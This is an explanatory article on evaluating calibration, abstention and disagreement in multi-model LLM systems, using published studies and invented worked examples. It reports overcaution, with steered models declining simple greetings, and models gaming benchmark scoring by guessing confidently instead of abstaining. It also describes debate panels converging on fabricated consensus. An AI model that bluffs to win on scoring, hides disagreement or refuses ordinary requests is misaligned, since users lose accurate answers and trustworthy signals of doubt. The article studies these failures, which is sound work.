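# Evaluating whether AI systems that combine several models know when they do not know

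## Systems that answer with several models, and what appropriate uncertainty means

A multi-model system uses two or more language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce one response. The models whose answers it compares or combines are its panel. According to *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), developers build such systems because no single model is reliable on everything and because models differ in what they get wrong.

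A panel also provides evidence of whether the answer changes with the choice of model, which one model alone cannot provide. Evaluating the system's uncertainty largely means finding out how the system uses that evidence. The evaluator checks whether the system's confidence matches how often it is right, whether it declines to answer when it should, and whether the user learns that the models disagreed. As a rough standard, uncertainty is appropriate when a user who takes the response at face value ends up about as sure as the system's record justifies.

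### Ways of combining models

Five designs matter here, and real systems often mix them.

The simplest way to combine several models is a majority vote, in which each model answers alone and the system returns the most common answer. Counting is enough when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free text needs some measure of similarity, and Chen and colleagues describe methods that pick the response closest to all the others. The vote count is also informative, since three to nothing is better evidence than two to one, but a system that returns only the winning answer discards it.

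A merging system instead has a model write a new answer from the candidate answers. LLM-Blender, the pioneer of this approach in the survey, uses one trained component to select the better candidates and another to compose the final text. This rewriting can remove signs that the candidates disagreed. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, warn that models summarising a debate are prone to produce a smooth consensus with no basis in the debate's log.

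In a checking design, one model writes and another reviews. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a review step called Critique in Researcher, an agent that compiles research reports. GPT drafts the report, and Claude then reviews its structure, completeness and citations. The reviewing model can also check an answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, run the first model's answer through a second model and record how much probability the second assigns to each piece of text, treating low probability as a warning sign.

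Discussion between models is usually called multi-agent debate. In the protocol that *Debate or Vote* (2025) formalises, each model first answers independently. The models then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and a majority vote typically settles the result. Most of the gain in accuracy may come from the vote. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a controlled comparison in which a vote over the first answers accounted for most of the gain, and longer debates often reduced accuracy.

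Debate can remove the disagreement that would help an evaluator spot errors. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces with usable verdicts in every round, the models were unanimous 39.5% of the time when they voted blind and 95.2% of the time after one round of debate. Accuracy moved by less than one point. Before the debate, at least one model had disagreed on two-thirds of the panel's errors, but by the third round every wrong verdict was unanimous. The models' arguments explain little of the jump in unanimity, since asking each model to look again without seeing the others' verdicts reproduced about 80% of it. The size of the effect might differ elsewhere because the 291 pieces lean towards easy cases, as the models gave unreadable verdicts more often on contested ones. Still, an evaluator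 of a debating system should obtain the answers the models gave before they saw each other's.

The fifth design, a cascade, starts with a cheap model and passes the question to a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. The system might check whether the first model's probability for its top answer clears a threshold, or whether the model gives the same answer to several versions of the prompt. Routing is similar, but the system picks a model before any of them has answered. Both save money, and both often leave only one answer, with nothing to compare it to. A cascade also fails when the first model is confident but wrong, because the question never reaches the stronger model.

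### What the system can return

Whatever happens inside, a system has four things it can give the user: an answer, a confidence, an abstention and a report of disagreement.

Confidence is the probability, stated or implied, that an answer is right. An unhedged answer such as "The treaty dates from 1648" implies near-certainty even though it states no probability. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system can achieve a very low selective risk by answering almost no questions, so neither measure means much without the other.

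Cross-model disagreement here is a difference in meaning between different models' answers to the same question, so "a quarter" and "25%" agree. A split is a question on which the panel's answers are not unanimous. A report of disagreement tells the user that the panel's answers conflict.

Microsoft's Researcher has a mode called Model Council, which runs GPT and Claude on the same question at the same time. It keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes that the other lacks. As of August 2026, the feature was open only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Microsoft suggests on its help page that users can then choose or combine the outputs "with higher confidence". Whether that extra confidence is justified depends on how often the two models are both wrong on the same question, which a summary of their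 agreement cannot show.

A system can also combine the four outputs, for example by answering, giving the answer a 60% probability and noting that one model disagreed. The best combination depends partly on the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as

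Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p,

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the confidence, and the equation has to hold for every value p that the system uses. Discrimination is how well a score ranks wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. It concerns only the order of the scores, so their actual values can be nonsense.

A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a system that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is accurate, but its confidence is far too low and doesn't help find the ten errors.

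*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example of the limits of calibration that carries over directly to question answering. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a system gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. If it reports 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time overall, but a user can't use that confidence to decide which answers to trust.

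Suppose a system answers 100 questions, getting 20 right with 99% confidence in each and 80 wrong with 95% confidence in each. Its accuracy and calibration are both very poor, but its discrimination is perfect because it gives every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

The last system is easier to repair than the one that always reports 50%. Given enough marked answers, an engineer could learn that "95%" means "wrong" and relabel it. Relabelling cannot help the constant 50%, because easy and hard questions get the same number. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove in general that adjusting a score after the fact can fix its calibration but cannot recover information the score has lost.

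### Two sources of uncertainty

Some uncertainty comes from the question itself. "Who won the election?" has no single answer until someone names the election, and whether a fair coin will land heads is a matter of chance. Other uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, when the question has a definite answer that the system does not know. The technical literature calls uncertainty from chance aleatoric and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Ambiguity fits neither label neatly, but for an evaluator it counts as uncertainty in the question, because more facts about the world will not settle what the user meant.

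Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show how to separate chance from missing knowledge numerically. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. For someone who draws a coin without knowing its kind, the best forecast is a 50% chance of heads, and its average squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who knows the kind can forecast 90% or 10%, which reduces the error to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So missing knowledge accounts for 0.16 of the original 0.25, and chance accounts for the other 0.09. What counts as missing knowledge rather than chance depends on what information is available. For example, a model with no internet connection can't find yesterday's exchange rate, but one with a search tool can easily look it up.

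The right response depends on why the system is uncertain. If the question is ambiguous, the system should ask for clarification or answer under each reading. If the outcome depends on chance, it should give a probability. If it lacks knowledge, it should search, use a stronger model or abstain. An evaluator cannot tell which of these is needed from disagreement between the models alone, since two well-informed models can disagree merely because they read the question differently.

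Missing knowledge is manageable when it produces signs such as low probabilities or answers that change between attempts. The hardest case is the confident error, a wrong answer given with high confidence. Gorbett and Jana point out that no signal drawn only from the model that produced the answer can detect these errors, because the probabilities look the same whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

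Training does not obviously solve this. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On questions unlike the training data, the predictions mostly tracked how consistently a model picked the same option, so when a model consistently picked a wrong option, its predicted accuracy was far too high. Models learn from text that contains falsehoods, and a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Yax and colleagues write that such errors "may not be detectable from the inside". The models answered without step-by-step reasoning and, by the paper's account, had at most about 9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest current systems.

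The best argument for a panel of models is that one model can expose another's confident error. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, a Llama model wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, with high confidence. A Qwen model reading that answer assigns "1942" a low probability, which reveals the error. But the method works only if the second model does not share the mistake. When two or more models assign a high probability to the same false answer, their false agreement makes the error look more trustworthy than it did before.

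### Why the whole system is under test

Even in very simple cases, we cannot infer a system's calibration by testing each model's calibration separately.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado construct an example with two forecasters, each of which always gives either 25% or 75%. The four possible pairs of forecasts are equally common. The event never happens when both give 25%, always happens when both give 75%, and happens half the time when they differ. Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. When one gives 25%, the other is equally likely to give 25% or 75%, so the event's frequency is the average of zero and 50%, which is 25%. But the mean of the two forecasts is 25% only when both give 25%, and in those cases the event never happens. The mean is too cautious at both ends because two forecasters who agree are stronger evidence than either alone, and averaging does not account for that.

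Combining models can also produce inconsistent probabilities. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes an agent in which one component puts a Republican win at 60% and another puts a Democratic win in the same election at 60%. These add up to 120%, even though each component can be well calibrated on the questions it receives.

Systems that combine real language models can be very overconfident. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a combined panel answered 76.9% of questions correctly, 2.0 points better than its best single member, but its mean confidence was 99.1%. A user who relied on that confidence would have been badly misled. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This probably contributed to the overconfidence, because a rule that counts every matching vote as independent evidence gives agreement too much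 weight.

An evaluation should therefore test the response that reaches the user, after any voting, merging and rewriting. Records of each model's answers still help explain failures, but good results for the individual models do not show that the whole system performs well.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. They describe a system that uses three models, A, B and C, to answer 1,000 questions, each with one correct answer. The system returns the majority answer, or model A's answer when all three differ. It never abstains, and it assigns a fixed confidence to each voting pattern.

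| Voting pattern (invented data) | Questions | System right | System wrong, another model right | No model right | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 700 | 665 | 0 | 35 | 98% | 95% |
| Two against one | 200 | 140 | 40 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All different | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 835 | 90 | 75 | 92.6% (mean) | 83.5% |

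In the two-against-one row, the fourth column shows the 40 questions answered correctly by the model that disagreed with the other two. In the row below, it shows the 50 questions where A was wrong and B or C was right.

The invented system's accuracy is 83.5%. Its three models together gave 1,995 correct answers (3 × 665) on the unanimous questions, 320 (2 × 140 + 40) where two outvoted one, and 80 (30 + 50) where all differed. That makes 2,395 correct answers out of 3,000, so the average model's accuracy is 79.8% and voting adds a little under four percentage points.

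The system's confidence is too high in every row, by 3 points where the models are unanimous, 20 where one dissents and 30 where all differ. Confidence is lower in the rows where accuracy is lower, so it does discriminate between rows, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within a row. In the 35 unanimous errors, the clearest cases of confident error, all three models give the same false answer, the system assigns it 98% confidence, and there is no disagreement to report. On 90 of the 300 splits, the system returned a wrong answer while another model on the panel had the right one, and a user who saw only the returned answer would not have known this.

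## What a wrong answer costs, and when to answer, abstain or report disagreement

In the invented example, the system answered all 1,000 questions and got 165 wrong. Whether it should have answered them all depends on how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one.

### The rule for abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

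p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k.

This is above zero only when p > k/(1 + k), so the system should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and the system should always guess. A chosen threshold t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t).

The rule comes from pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best way to reject doubtful cases, using penalties instead of points. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that a classifier should abstain when the expected penalty for predicting exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever the chance of error is above 25%, which is the same 75% threshold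 as before.

If the invented system answers everything at k = 3, it scores 835 − 3 × 165 = 340. The table gives the scores of four policies at four penalties.

| Policy (invented data) | Questions answered | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 835 | 670 | 340 | −650 |
| Abstain when all three models differ | 900 | 805 | 710 | 520 | −50 |
| Answer only when unanimous | 700 | 665 | 630 | 560 | 350 |
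| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy depends on the penalty k. When all three models differ, the system's answers are right 30% of the time, so answering scores better than abstaining only if k is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. When two models agree against the third, the answers are right 70% of the time, and answering is better until k reaches about 2.3. When all three agree, answering is better until k reaches 19, and above that the system should always abstain. An evaluator who picks k after seeing the results can therefore make almost any of these policies look best, so evaluators should fix k in advance or report scores for several values.

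The p in the rule also has to be the real chance of being right. At k = 3, the invented system states 90% confidence in its two-against-one answers, which is above the 75% threshold, so it gives those answers and scores 520. If it had used its real accuracy on them, 70%, it would have abstained and scored 560. At k = 1, every stated confidence is above the 50% threshold, so the system answers everything and scores 670 instead of 710. In both cases it loses 40 points through overconfidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale and describes the scoring as an incentive that can't ensure a model knows its true chance of success.

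### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set k at zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is a large part of why models state falsehoods confidently.

Half of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that generates only valid statements could also be used to test whether a statement is valid, so generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying them. Roughly, they prove that a model's rate of generated errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains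 no errors.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored discourages this. When a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead lost 1 point, the same guess would lose about 0.99 points on average. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by test scores, so models can end up guessing rather than abstaining even if nobody intends it.

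Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if a right answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing.

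Kalai and colleagues checked how common this marking is in ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a bluff may still score higher than an honest abstention. The sample is small and dates from mid-2025, but these benchmarks were among the ones developers quoted most.

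The same incentive applies to a multi-model system, and voting can make it worse. If two models abstain and the third guesses, a vote that ignores abstentions returns the guess.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing tests rather than creating another hallucination test, because developers would still care more about the main leaderboards. One possible instruction is to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have similarly penalised wrong answers.

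Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best for some users, and no score can determine which is better. A model that is told the penalty can guess when it is zero and abstain when it is high. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for a public benchmark, because harm varies with the problem and the user. Someone evaluating one system for one purpose can estimate that harm more easily.

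The 2026 paper tests the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. The researchers added a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every model's score per question, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. The safeguard also helped when the stated penalty was zero, but for that test the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers, so the result is little evidence about abstaining.

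Stating the penalty in the prompt had some effect by itself. When answers were scored with a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains.

### Whether models follow the penalty

Other tests are less encouraging. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for wrong answers, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and also asked for their confidence. The models almost never abstained, even at penalties where the rule called for abstaining on most questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, had found much the same with 11 leading models, which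 typically abstained less than 1% of the time on mathematics, medical and science questions while getting more than 10% wrong.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain, withholding every answer whose stated confidence fell below the k/(1 + k) threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models they report, but all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidences were too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, for example, with an average gap of 84 points between confidence and accuracy. An external threshold can't correct this overconfidence, only a model's failure to act on the confidence it states.

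A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions. The main set of 12 model versions abstained on 20% of questions when given a threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

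Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they did not have to estimate it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. An evaluator can check whether a system follows the threshold by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, the system should answer fewer questions, and it should never answer one that it declined at a lower threshold.

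Some evidence suggests that models use confidence when deciding whether to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to a model's abstentions to find the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. This is the threshold the model actually uses, which may be far from the one it was given. According to Moon, the same research found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was only 10%.

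Kalai and colleagues saw more abstention at higher thresholds, whereas the two earlier tests found abstention rates near zero. The questions may explain part of the difference, since SimpleQA covers obscure facts and the other tests lean towards reasoning. They can't explain all of it, because four of Moon's small models showed no clear increase in abstention between the 75% and 90% thresholds on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show whether current systems change how often they abstain in response to a stated penalty.

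In a multi-model system, the program that combines the models' answers can apply the threshold itself, which is easier than relying on the models to obey it. Moon tried a version of this with single models, asking each whether its answer was correct and using answers already marked right or wrong to convert the reply into a probability. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, the models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions, so coverage fell as the threshold rose, as it should. The gain in score over the "I abstain" line was clear at 50% and small or uncertain at the higher thresholds. When Moon took the conversion from one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less popular subjects, the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining, so the marked answers need to come from questions similar to those the system will face.

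### Objections to blaming the marking

Penalizing wrong answers during training can change how often a model abstains. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for errors. Its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that models guess because guessing is rewarded, arguing that a model only computes the next piece of text and so never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also a piece of text, and rewards can make it more or less likely.

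A better objection is that the marking may be only one of several causes of hallucination. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but ran no experiment to separate them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two further explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be right on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed set of answers and say "I don't know" to everything else. The other is training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. New marking schemes for benchmarks would not remove that reward.

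Another objection to abstaining is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, thinks users could quickly give up on ChatGPT if it admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. The invented system also abstains 30% of the time under its best policy at k = 3. A user who gets no answer to 300 questions out of 1,000 might well prefer a worse system that always answers.

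But at least one model had the right answer on 260 of those 300 questions. A scheme that marks each response as right, wrong or abstained has no category for showing the user both candidate answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete.

### When reporting disagreement pays

The case for reporting disagreement depends on three conditions, any of which can fail. Disagreement between the models must predict error, the user must be able to act on it, and checking must avoid more loss than it causes.

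In the invented data, splits predict error very well. The system is wrong on 130 of its 300 splits (43%) and on 35 of its 700 unanimous answers (5%). Something similar is likely in real systems, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that are guessing will often guess differently. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

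The safeguard in the 2026 SimpleQA test roughly measures the effect. The share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1, so the published scores can be used to estimate what the safeguard withheld.

| Model | Right, before and after the safeguard | Wrong, before and after (calculated) | Share of withheld answers that were wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about 66% |
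| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about 81% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about 77% |

Answers that changed between attempts were wrong far more often than answers in general. But both attempts came from the same model, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement between different models. Even with the safeguard, between 9% and 20% of all questions got a wrong answer that the model had judged consistent.

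Whether the user can act on a disagreement between the models matters even more. In the invented system's 200 two-against-one questions, the majority is right on 140, the dissenting model on 40 and no model on 20. Suppose we deduct 0.2 points per question, or 40 points in all, because the user has to look at both answers.

| Response to the 200 questions (invented data) | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 |
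|---|---|---|
| Give the majority answer | 80 | −40 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Show both, and the user recognises the right one | 140 | 140 |
| Show both, and the user can't tell and takes the majority | 40 | −80 |
| Show both, and the user picks at random | −60 | −280 |

The user who can recognise the right answer gets 180 questions right, uses neither answer on the remaining 20, and loses 40 points for checking. This standard is demanding because the user must also notice when both answers are wrong. A user who spots the right answer whenever it is there, but accepts a wrong one on those 20 questions, scores 80 at k = 3.

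The user who can't tell the answers apart is 40 points worse off than if the system had hidden the disagreement. Picking at random is even worse because it ignores the vote. A system that shows two answers should therefore also show which one has more support.

Most users will be somewhere between these extremes. If a user can tell which answer is right on a share q of the questions and takes the majority answer on the rest, the score at k = 3 is 220q − 80. Reporting disagreement then beats silently giving the majority answer once q passes 18%, but it beats abstaining only once q passes 36%. A pharmacist shown two drug doses could probably pick the right one often enough to pass 36%, but a patient probably couldn't. Measuring q requires experiments with users, which a later section covers.

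The third premise concerns how much effort a check takes. Mohamadi and colleagues note that checking can take milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof or a medical review. Suppose a user can always tell whether an answer is right. Let a be the share of questions on which the system's answer is right, d the share on which only another model is right, and n the share on which none is. Before subtracting the effort of checking, showing all the answers gains d(1 + k) + nk per question over giving the system's answer, because the user replaces some errors with right answers and abstains on the rest. It gains a + d over abstaining. The smaller of the two gains is the most that a check is worth.

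For the two-against-one questions, a is 0.7, d is 0.2 and n is 0.1. A check is worth up to 0.9 points at k = 3, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 0. So if each check deducts 0.2 points, reporting disagreement gains nothing when errors carry no penalty (k = 0), even with a perfect user.

Over all 1,000 questions at k = 3, a system that reports every split scores 760 if the user can always recognise the right answer. This assumes that comparing three answers carries the same 0.2 penalty as comparing two. The best policy without reporting scores 560. If the user always takes the system's own answer after looking, reporting every split scores 280, less than the 340 for answering everything and reporting nothing.

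### Flagging too often

A system that flagged every answer as doubtful would miss no errors, but in the invented data the user would then have to check the 700 unanimous answers, which would deduct 140 points (0.2 per check). Catching all 35 errors among them would save only 105 points at k = 3 (0.15 per check). The same calculation applies when a system mistakes a difference in wording for a split, because the user spends a check comparing two answers that mean the same thing.

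Frequent flags can also lead users to stop checking them. The majority is right on 70% of the two-against-one questions, so a user who checks every flag will mostly find that the system's answer was correct. If the user then ignores the flags and takes the majority answer, the score for those 200 questions returns to −40 at k = 3, whereas abstaining would have scored 0.

If users will tolerate only a limited number of flags, the best place to use them depends on the penalty k. At k = 1, the system should, without a flag, answer two-against-one questions and abstain when all three models differ. Adding a flag gains 0.3 points on a two-against-one question and 0.6 on a three-way difference, after the deduction for checking. At k = 3, the system should abstain on both without a flag, and adding one gains 0.7 points on a two-against-one question and 0.6 on a three-way difference. The two-against-one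 gain is slightly larger here because the right answer is more often among those shown.

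## Choosing the questions and marking the answers

Each of the 1,000 invented questions has one correct answer, so a well-informed system could in principle get them all right. Users also ask questions that nobody can answer as worded. A test needs some of these because even a system that knows a lot of facts may invent an answer when a question leaves out a vital detail.

### Questions with no direct answer

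*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions into six types. The table gives an example of each, the right behaviour (which largely follows its marking instructions) and a likely reason for a split.

| Type of question | Example | Right behaviour | Likely reason for a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Is there life elsewhere in our galaxy? | Say that nobody knows | The models are guessing |
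| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Point out that leopards have no wings | Only some models noticed the mistake |
| Missing details | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | Ask how much the dog weighs | The models assumed different weights |
| Unclear intent | Do I have to pay for an NHS prescription? | Ask where the user lives, or answer for each part of the UK | The models read the question differently |
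| Outdated facts | Who is the German chancellor? | Look it up, or give a dated answer and warn that it may have changed | One model has newer training data |
| Matter of opinion | Is jazz better than rock? | Say that there is no single right answer | The models picked different opinions |

When two models give different answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, unless the question is ambiguous. For example, NHS prescriptions are free in Scotland and Wales, but many adults in England pay for them. If the question is whether NHS prescriptions are free, a model that answers "yes" and a model that answers "no" may both be right. A vote would only show which reading is more common, but the user needs to know that the answer depends on where they live. An evaluator should therefore label every question by type before the test and count disagreements separately for each type.

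Agreement can mislead in the same way. If all three models answer as though the user lives in England, the system has no disagreement to report and a user in Glasgow gets the wrong answer. A majority can also be out of date. DW, the German broadcaster, found that an AI assistant still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. If the training data for two models on a panel predates that change and the third model's data includes it, the system should go with the dissenting answer.

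### Writing the questions

The easiest way to make an unanswerable question is to remove necessary information from an answerable one. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with mathematics and science problems, keeping each original and adding a copy without the text before the final question. They did the same with medical questions by removing the patient's details. A system should answer the original and abstain on the copy, so it can't score well by abstaining on every medical question.

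*EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in systems of many AI agents, warns that altered questions may not resemble real requests. A real user is more likely to forget one detail than to leave out the whole problem, so the test should include questions that users have asked. Removing text also doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues rejected one set of web searches because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without the missing passage. Before using an altered question, an evaluator should have someone try to answer it.

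An "unanswerable" label based on a changed fact can go out of date. To find facts that had changed, Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated list of questions about current affairs. They labelled a question unanswerable if its answer differed between the versions, because every model they tested had finished training before the December version appeared. The same question may be easy for a newer model or one that can search the web.

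The test also needs ordinary prompts that give no reason to abstain, because without them a system that abstains too often can look successful. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of several models to make them abstain more. The abstention rate rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, but it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on simple conversation openers. One altered model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" that there was no prior conversation or context.

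The share of unanswerable questions in a test affects what share of a system's abstentions are justified. Suppose a system abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. In a test with 500 of each, 350 of its 375 abstentions are justified, or 93%. If only 100 of 2,000 real questions are unanswerable, it makes 70 justified abstentions and 95 unjustified ones, so only 42% are justified. Evaluators should report the two abstention rates separately, since a combined figure applies only to the mix of questions tested.

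Some of the answerable questions should be hard enough that the system does not know the answer. AA-Omniscience, which a later section covers, tests abstention with such questions.

### What AbstentionBench found

AbstentionBench, released in June 2025, was the first large test of abstention across many kinds of question. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing question sets and kept those in which abstaining was sometimes right. With the altered mathematics and science problems, they had 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, and measured how often each model abstained when it should.

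Qwen2.5 32B had the best average, 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Results varied widely between datasets. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers, but they almost never abstained on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Size hardly mattered. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters averaged 66%, 64% and 68%. On most datasets, models rarely abstained unnecessarily, so the main problem was answering too often.

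Training for reasoning made this worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, with the ordinary models that developers had trained to produce them.

| Reasoning model | Ordinary model | Accuracy, ordinary to reasoning | Correct abstention, ordinary to reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | Llama 3.3 70B | 78% to 81% | 66% to 46% |
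| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 32B | 75% to 80% | 71% to 43% |

Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, according to the published finding. That figure is in percentage points, the average of falls of 20 and 28, so the models lost roughly a third of their correct abstentions.

The comparison covers only two pairs of models. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, abstained correctly 66% of the time, close to the best, although there was no ordinary version to compare it with. The procedure may also have contributed to the fall in abstention. When the reasoning models finished or ran out of space for their working, the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer" before the reply, which might encourage a model to answer rather than abstain. But when the researchers gave s1.1 more space for its working, its accuracy rose while abstention stayed flat or fell. The insertion can't easily explain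 that result, because every run included the same words.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers, which would fit Kalai and colleagues' argument about marking. They had some direct evidence from Tülu, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Average abstention fell during the stage that rewarded correct answers, but only from 67% to 66% in the larger model and from 53% to 51% in the smaller one. So this kind of reward doesn't always reduce abstention much, at least in the amount that Tülu received.

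### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

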